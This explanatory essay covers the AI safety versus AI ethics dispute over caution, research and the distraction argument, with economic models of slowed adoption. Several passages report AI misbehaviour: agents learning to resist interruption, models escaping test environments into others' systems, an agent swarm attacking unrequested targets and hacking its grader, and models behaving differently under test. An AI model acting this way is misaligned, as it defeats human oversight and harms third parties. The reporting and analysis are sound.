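# Caution and Research on AI: Whether Study Reduces Risk or Distracts from Present Harms

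## What are the three claims, and how did the dispute begin?

For more than fifteen years, researchers have argued in public about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems may become. Some urge caution. They warn governments and the public, and they ask for restraint in the form of rules, delays, pauses or bans. People who urge caution usually also ask for more research on how AI systems behave (technical study) and how they affect people and institutions (social study). Some critics doubt that research makes anybody safer. Others object to the warnings because talk of a future catastrophe may draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, sexual deepfakes and lost work.

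The dispute contains three separate claims:

1. Caution about AI should come with more study of it.
2. Study alone does not lower the risk.
3. Warnings about future AI take attention or resources from the harms AI does now. This is the distraction argument.

Accepting one of these claims doesn't mean taking a side on the others, though in practice people treat them as linked. The claim that caution should come with study is a recommendation. The claim that study alone does not lower risk is about cause and effect: knowledge of a danger changes nothing until somebody acts on it, for example by passing a law or holding back a product. The distraction argument is also about cause and effect, but it concerns how warnings affect readers, funders and legislators, and it need not involve research at all.

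A person can accept or reject each of the three claims without contradiction, which gives eight possible positions. For example, someone can want more study and still think it insufficient. Someone can also accept that warnings about future danger draw press coverage away from present harms, and keep issuing them because the future danger is so much larger. The oddest position is probably to want both caution and study while believing that study alone would be enough, but even this is sensible because the study may take longer than building the AI systems.

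### AI safety and AI ethics

Two research communities do most of the arguing. AI safety researchers work mainly on severe risks from increasingly capable systems, above all existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of their technical work is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. AI ethics researchers work mainly on present harms, and on fairness, accountability and power.

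In 2016, for example, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind published safety research on interrupting a machine that learns from rewards. If being shut down reduces the rewards such a machine receives, it may learn to keep people away from the switch. Armstrong and Orseau looked for ways to train it so that it would not learn to resist interruptions. In a comment in the journal *Nature* that October, the technology scholars Crawford and Calo described the idea as a "red button" for researchers to press if a system seemed to be getting out of control.

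Their comment also mentions a typical piece of ethics research. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney searched Google for first names and looked at the advertisements beside the results. Names common among black people were 25% more likely than white-identifying names to bring up an advertisement for a criminal-records search. Sweeney had measured a problem in a product people used every day, while Armstrong and Orseau had analyzed mathematically a problem that no product had yet caused. Much of the later dispute is about how much weight to give work like Armstrong and Orseau's.

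Relations between the two communities have been poor. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that they "despise each other", though he thinks it is exaggerated. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the division into two camps a caricature. Members of each camp disagree among themselves, and people on both sides support many of the same policies. The names have stuck, but they are also misleading. If "safety" refers only to extinction, it leaves out harms such as biased policing, which makes the people subjected to it less safe. Concern for future generations is an ethical position, so "ethics" hardly belongs to one side.

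The three claims do not divide neatly between the communities either. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, places himself mostly on the safety side and treats alignment research as essential. He also reports, and seems to share, a growing feeling among safety researchers that alignment research is no longer enough and that somebody may need to "pull the brakes" on AI's capabilities. He regards the distraction argument as unproven. Crawford and Calo believe that fears about the future are distracting researchers, and in response they want much more social research on AI.

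A third combination is to make the distraction argument without calling for further research. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) do this in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to a famous open letter. They make the argument at full strength and ask for regulation. They are researchers themselves, so not calling for more research is not a sign of hostility to study.

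### From study to restraint, 2009–2023

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panellists were generally sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. They also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. But they agreed that more research on methods for understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted research on the intelligence explosion itself, starting with a better definition, so that people could judge how likely it was.

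So in the first organised discussion, the request for study came from people who mostly did not believe in the danger. The group that examined these fears also made a mild distraction argument. It wanted scientists to explain to outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panel's nearer problems included privacy, getting machines to explain their reasoning, and the use of AI by criminals or hostile governments, which Horvitz and Selman believed had not yet happened.

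The panel barely discussed restraint, although AAAI's terms of reference mentioned policies to constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. The members met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 amid a moratorium on their own research into recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman limited the parallel, noting that the biologists had faced a sudden new power to modify genes, whereas AI scientists openly said their own progress was somewhat disappointing. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general view that the field needed "careful study but no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings at the time came from outside AI, and the panellists found them alarmist.

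Selman dates the change of mood to about five years later and attributes it mainly to machine perception starting to work. In the spring of 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the release of a Hollywood film as the occasion for an article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They argued that humanity would presumably prepare if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, but that it was doing almost nothing to prepare for AI, and that little serious research was going on outside four non-profit institutes.

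They asked for research. They noted that others had proposed a treaty against autonomous weapons, but did not ask AI developers to slow down. Three of the four had a relevant interest, because they sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the institutes they named. The University of Cambridge (2014) openly mentioned this when it publicised the article as a call for more research.

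The following January, another of the four institutes, the Future of Life Institute, organised the request on a much larger scale through an open letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends more research in fields from computer security to economics, law and philosophy to ensure that increasingly capable systems are "robust and beneficial". Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Four days later, Elon Musk promised $10 million in grants for the research, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

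More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including both chairs of the AAAI panel, the three founders of DeepMind, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning that AI could destroy humanity. People who agreed about very little else could all sign it because it was only a request for study. It obliged no company to slow down and contained no estimate of how bad things might get.

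Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, wanted attention to go to present harms instead. In June 2016 she wrote in the New York Times, in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, that warnings from Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called the hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems" of the present. Her examples were sexism, racism and other discrimination built into the algorithms that sort people and choose what advertisements they see.

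The *Nature* comment that she wrote with Calo four months later turned this into a programme of research. They pointed out that AI systems were already at work in hospitals and courtrooms, but there was no agreed method for assessing their lasting effects on people. They illustrated the gap with a machine-learning method, described in 2015, that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It did well in most situations but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the records used to train the system rarely showed them as having needed further care. Understanding the error requires knowledge of the hospital's rules as well as the software. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to pay for much more work of this kind.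 They also complained that existing methods of ethical design were little help in deciding whether to build a system at all, which comes close to a case for restraint.

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the developers would not agree to one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue.

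The plan combined caution with study. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit, and developers were to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and reliable. The signatories clearly did not think study would be enough without rules. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research. More than 31,000 people have signed, but no leading laboratory paused.

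To support its statement that AI can pose "profound risks", the letter's first footnote begins by citing a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", a critique of ever-larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four did not welcome the citation and published a reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognize it, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

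The critics' "none" is too strong. The letter's second paragraph asks whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and the letter includes the proposal on synthetic media that the critics had just endorsed. They are right that it mentions neither the workers nor the data.

They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust the output of chatbots too readily and to blame the machine for what its builders did. If so, such warnings do some harm directly, even if they draw no attention away from present harms. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI affects most, including gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders, to have a say. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed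 campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also raised a more practical problem with the pause, which was that nobody had said what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

Bristow and colleagues observe that the tension between the two communities was already years old by then, but that the open letters and press coverage made it much more visible. It did not ease on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside work against dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included the pioneering researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind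 and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems.

Strictly, the sentence is a request for priority. It doesn't specify any research to fund or restraint to adopt, which may help explain why the heads of those companies could sign it. The organisers were a little more specific in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where the director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails and new institutions. The release also says that addressing the harms people already feel is crucial. Critics were unpersuaded, and within weeks a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about doomsday.

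Some campaigners asked for both at once. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, called for three US policies to deal with current and future harms together. In 2025 the institute published a demand for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers could build it safely. The ban would therefore last at least until safety research had succeeded. More than 134,000 people have signed the demand.

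### Coxon's resignation, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger paddo reported that they had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as an earlier safety researcher's resignation from OpenAI.

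Coxon told CNN that today's models frightened him less than the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent. The AAAI panellists had considered such an intelligence explosion very unlikely in 2009.

His former colleagues did much to spread the alarm by agreeing with him. The next morning, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected similar statements from current or former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and reasonably asked whether producing such a plan was Hubinger's job.

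Hubinger's admission fits two of the three claims equally well. It can be read as evidence that researchers need more time and money to solve the problem, or as a reason to doubt that study is enough, since a company with a whole team on the problem keeps building AI without a solution.

Coxon's own aims were less clear. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that he offered no proof, named no project to shut down and proposed no law, and so was more likely to cause anxiety than change. His accusation of racing implies that he wanted slower work, but his posts don't say so explicitly. Forlini guessed that his warning spread further than earlier ones because OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into other people's computer systems, and because the public was already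 worried about jobs and the electricity that data centres use. If so, worry about present harms helped a warning about the future to spread, which would be surprising if the two simply competed for attention. But this is one reporter's guess, and other critics revived the distraction argument that same autumn.

Politicians explicitly called for restraint, and so, more surprisingly, did the company Coxon had left. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had that week urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" around AI before it was too late. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and called for pacing, which would slow the growth of AI's capabilities without stopping it.

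## Why join caution to study, and which should come first?

Amodei was asking for time, as the signatories of the 2023 letter had done, but time does not make anything safer unless somebody uses it. Most people who want AI to slow down want researchers to use that time, and there are good reasons to ask for a slowdown and research together.

Study shows which precautions are needed. A hospital that knows about its pneumonia software's mistake with asthma can guard against that mistake and use the rest of the advice, but if it knew only that the software was sometimes dangerous, it would have to trust all of the advice or none of it. Study also shows when a precaution can end. If nobody did the research, for example, the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

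Study can also show whether precautions work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reviewed the science with guidance from more than 100 experts. They found that there is still limited evidence on how well developers' risk management methods work in practice, partly because developers report and monitor incidents too little.

Caution helps study in return by preserving the option to act on its findings. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can download a copy. If researchers find a danger a month later, nobody can withdraw the model.

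In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), twenty-five researchers, including three Turing Award winners and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, made the joint request in detail. They asked large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use, citing estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Because those estimates count publications rather than budgets, they don't show how big an increase the researchers wanted. The money was for more than alignment, and their list of problems includes reducing bias, defending against misuse, testing for dangerous capabilities and working out what happens inside large models.

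They admitted that they did not know whether technical work could solve these problems in time, so they also asked for restraint. They wanted developers to have to prove that their plans kept risk within acceptable limits, and governments to be ready to halt development. Requirements would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Until such laws existed, companies were to publish "if-then" commitments naming the safety measures they would take if a model turned out to have a particular dangerous capability.

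The request for a third of the budget seems to have achieved little. No leading company appears to have announced that it spends that much, and outsiders can rarely check what a company spends on safety. OpenAI had made a smaller promise in July 2023, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team the following May. The if-then commitments did better. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing risk as their models improve, though most such measures are still voluntary. It's probably easier for a company to promise to act if something alarming turns up than to spend a third of its research budget now.

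### What a year of study is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much caution and study depend on each other. A company has finished a system that has a 5% chance of being harmful. The system brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is harmful, in arbitrary units. Waiting a year lowers the benefit to 9. During that year, researchers could run a study that catches 80% of harmful systems and never flags a safe one.

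| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 |
| Wait a year without study | 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55 |
| Wait, with a study that can stop release | 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 7.55 |
| Wait, with a study that cannot stop release | 3.55 |

Waiting alone loses 0.95. The study then adds 4, but only if somebody will act on a bad result. If the company would release the system whatever the researchers found, it would do better to skip the study and release straight away.

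Waiting for the study can be worthwhile even if it misses most harmful systems. If it catches a share d of them, waiting is worth 8.55 − 5 × (1 − d), which exceeds the 4.5 from immediate release when d is above 19%. The threshold is this low because the possible harm is large compared with the value lost by delaying a year.

Study can also justify releasing a system that caution alone would have blocked. If the probability of harm were 15%, releasing now would be worth −6.5, and a company with no way to learn more should never release the system. Waiting for the results of the same study would be worth 4.65. A system that passed would have about a 3% chance of being harmful, so study is useful to people who want to sell AI as well as people who fear it.

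The example omits several things. Real studies cost money and raise false alarms, although this one, with 80% detection, could wrongly block up to about 36% of safe systems and still be worth waiting for. A rival may release something equally dangerous during the year. The example also includes no chance to repair a harmful system or withdraw it after release, and it ignores harms that appear only when many people use a product. The figure of 100 for the harm is arbitrary, and anyone who thinks the harm could be human extinction would want a very different number.

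The 80% detection rate is the most doubtful assumption in the example. The *International AI Safety Report* says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection. Researchers most need to catch systems that behave well only when they recognise a test. The real detection rate could therefore be lowest for the most harmful systems, but the example uses the same rate for every system.

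A company that would bear only part of the harm may also release too early. Suppose it would bear a fifth, so 20 instead of 100. Releasing now is then worth 8.5 to the company and waiting for the study 8.35, so it would release, even though waiting is better by about 3 for society as a whole.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule much like the third row of the table. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a product immediately or must test it in a restricted setting, and then uses the results to permit release or order withdrawal. They find that a tax on the expected harm, though simpler, falls short because developers differ in how risky they think their products are, and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

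### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Most economic work on this question is about how fast a new technology should spread. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to how capable it is, and some of them cannot switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. People learn this by waiting, however little they use the technology.

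A sector should switch once its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that disaster strikes now, times the chance that the sector could not switch back, times all the losses that would follow.

In their numerical example, the chance that there will ever be a disaster starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Twenty years without a disaster reduce the 20% to about 8%, and forty reduce it to about 3%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and by their formula no sector should use it for roughly the first 18, partly because it starts out no better than the old one. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should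 take almost 60 years.

In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because greater capability also means greater damage, and rapid growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters. The direction of this result is more believable than the number of years. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future by 4% a year, and growth of 3.8% almost cancels this, so permanent damage counts as about 500 times its initial annual amount, compared with about 71 times when growth is 2.6%. When the possible damage is small compared with the benefit, the result reverses and faster growth favours faster adoption.

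Private firms in the model adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage, like the company in the invented example. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but it would require detailed knowledge of the damage. A cruder policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. This supports a slow rollout more directly than it supports the 2023 letter's pause in training.

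In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist in Toronto, disputes the assumption that people learn by waiting. He calls learning by waiting "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. In his two-period model, the more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover a harm before they choose how much to use it in the second.

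If people can go back to the old technology, learning by doing always favours faster adoption. Suppose a system yields 10 a year if it is safe and loses 100 a year if it is harmful. A year of full use would reveal which, and next year counts for 90% as much as this one. A regulator who thinks there is a 12% chance that the system is harmful expects to lose 3.2 in the first year. In Gans's model she should allow it anyway, because she will keep it in the second year only if it is safe, which adds an expected gain of about 7.9. Allowing it is worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below about 16%.

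If adoption cannot be reversed, it is often best to start with some uses and delay others. With the same numbers, a regulator who puts the probability of harm at 8% should begin with about 58% of possible uses, and one who puts it at 10% should begin with about 44%. Without any chance to learn, the first would allow all uses and the second none, so learning makes the optimist more cautious but lets the mild pessimist allow more. If the learning happens in a lab instead, it never speeds up adoption, and it gives an optimist a reason to delay when adoption is irreversible.

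Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with medicines and building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. In schools, for example, generative AI may make it harder to assess students and so discourage them at first, but later give them a new kind of personal tuition. A short trial would pick up only the first effect. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

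This argument is strong for many present harms, because people can notice a biased hiring tool and stop using it. It is much weaker for existential risk, because learning by doing is impossible when a harm leaves no survivors, and safe use before then may be falsely reassuring.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. Their regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned or exactly how much the developer stands to gain from taking risks. They prove that no policy guarantees a better outcome in the worst case than a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. In this model, a developer that goes more slowly than the cap does no harm to society, because going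 slowly leaves room to stop if bad news arrives.

This comes close to a mathematical case for pacing. But the proof does not establish where to set the limit, how to enforce it or who should decide, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave those questions to democratic debate. They also call the 2023 letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. That is a fair point about what a pause would have lost. It is a weaker criticism of the people who signed, because they could not have known how things would turn out, and even a 10% risk of harm usually does not materialise.

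### How much to spend

The size of the effort is a separate question from its speed. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones finds that spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it could be justified. In a fuller model, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role*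 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general, without relying on an unusual philosophy about the far future.

The weak point in Jones's argument is how much spending would reduce the risk. If it cannot reduce the risk at all, the right amount to spend is zero, however terrible the risk. Jones's figures are therefore a good reason to search hard for measures that work. They don't show that research is the best use of the money, since a government could also spend it on inspectors, or accept lower growth in exchange for slower development.

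### Acting before the evidence is in

Legislators know much less than the regulators in these models, who at least start with a probability. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call the legislators' problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

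The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Researchers now have robust evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but they rely on theory, modelling and laboratory experiments for dangers that depend on future capabilities. Waiting for evidence therefore tends to favour action on present harms, regardless of which risks are larger.

Companies have sometimes acted without conclusive evidence. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards before releasing them. This was sensible, if limited, because the burden of the safeguards was far smaller than the harm they might prevent.

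In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) generalizes this, arguing that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. An emergency room admits many patients with harmless chest pain to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse.

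Price cites the space shuttle Challenger as a warning. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued for hours that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials challenged them, Thiokol's managers gave way, and all seven crew members died. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers he asked put the risk at about one in 100.

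An obvious objection is that this rule would let anyone block anything by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for disaster from AI are far from tiny. That is true, but Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and call such estimates meaningless, because there are no past cases to check them against. I think Price's rule survives only in a modest form, in which "take it seriously" can justify precautions on weak evidence if they impose little burden, but more burdensome precautions need stronger evidence.

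Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made a similar distinction in 2024 in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted scientific understanding to inform all AI policy, and a "high evidentiary standard" for the risks behind any policy that commits a government heavily. They proposed to map the risks, measure how much AI adds to each one, map the possible remedies, and then agree on which remedies would suit which circumstances. This approach is attractive because a government that bans the wrong thing loses its benefits and may find the ban hard to repeal.

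Politicians and investors made the same demand, with less patience for the research. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at the dangers of advanced models, he said regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

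Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting the evidence. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, for example, while subtler biases remain in how it describes people.

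Companies have a legal reason not to look for dangers in their products. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about writing down dangers, because a plaintiff may later use the document in court. If the law doesn't require a company to record its products' risks, the company can be safer from lawsuits if it doesn't know them.

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, much like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it, much like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass process rules, because they help people understand the risk. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count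 in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

They concede that paperwork is a burden, but point out that the largest developers had already promised to do much of the work voluntarily. They also answer the objection that the information could later lead to stricter rules. If it does, they argue, that will be because it persuaded people, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

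The two sides are closer on process rules than their tone suggests. The 2024 proposal mentioned incident reporting and monitoring but gave regulators no definite role. Its successor, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, which 20 authors published in *Science* in 2025, calls for policy that speeds up the production of evidence as well as policy that follows it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers agree on, recommends that governments set up reporting by leading developers. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

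There is a good case for putting process rules first, since they are fairly cheap and improve every later decision. But these rules, like study alone, cannot stop a release. A government that adopted all 15 policies and no others would know much more about dangerous systems, but would have to rely on courts, customers and embarrassment to keep them off the market. Where a harm might be irreversible, the government needs the power to stop a release before the study is finished, even if it never uses that power.

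### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues also have a historical reason to distrust calls for more evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Industries used similar arguments about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of delay. He later broke with the company and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

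The resemblance is partly about money. A 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some time worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Casper and colleagues report that five of the 2024 proposal's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and founders of AI companies, had ties to industry that the proposal did not disclose. The proposal later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Readers were entitled to know about these ties, which are a reason to check the argument but don't refute it. The other 12 authors had reached the same conclusion.

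The comparison fails in more important ways. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors could count the deaths. The AI systems that might pose an existential risk do not exist yet, so a scientist can honestly ask for more evidence without wanting to cause delay. Tobacco companies also denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Finally, delaying a useful medical AI system may lead to deaths, while delaying a cigarette does the public no harm.

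The comparison fits present harms better. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford University, dismissed rules against AI discrimination, saying there had not been "massive evidence" of a problem. Researchers had been publishing such evidence for more than a decade, beginning with studies like Latanya Sweeney's.

For future harms, ozone depletion is a closer precedent than tobacco. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, point out that scientists predicted the damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it. That prediction led people to look for it.

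## What could researchers do with more time if AI development slowed?

Like Koh and Sanguanmoo, Amodei (2026) found the 2023 letter premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that a pause had "made little sense back then", because the question was always what to do with the extra time. Models in 2023 could not act coherently as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and they were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared slowing down to study their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

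By September 2026 he thought researchers would have plenty to do. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even a year or two more before models reached critical capabilities, and they spent that time on alignment.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. There had also been an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. The damage was small, but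 Amodei worried that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The comparison with bacteria is a little unfair to the people who signed the 2023 letter. They wanted the six months partly to write shared safety protocols, which didn't require a stronger model. More than three years later, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that pacing had become popular although "no one knows what that means". Amodei's argument is stronger for technical research, since nobody could have studied how a swarm of agents comes to attack strangers' computers before any model could do it.

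### What researchers would use the time for

Researchers would spend some of the time testing models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers register a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed number of days. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. It would probably have to lengthen as models improve, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only on long tasks or when many agents work together, as in the Hugging Face incident.

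Developers also need time to improve security, because they cannot control a stolen model. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, warns in *How to pace the US frontier* that US companies are far from able to keep out a hostile government.

A slowdown could free computing power as well as time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable, 19% to serve customers, and 4% for other research, such as safety. If a rule cut the share for capability research to about 20%, the company could use 51% for customers and 11% for the other research, almost three times as much as before.

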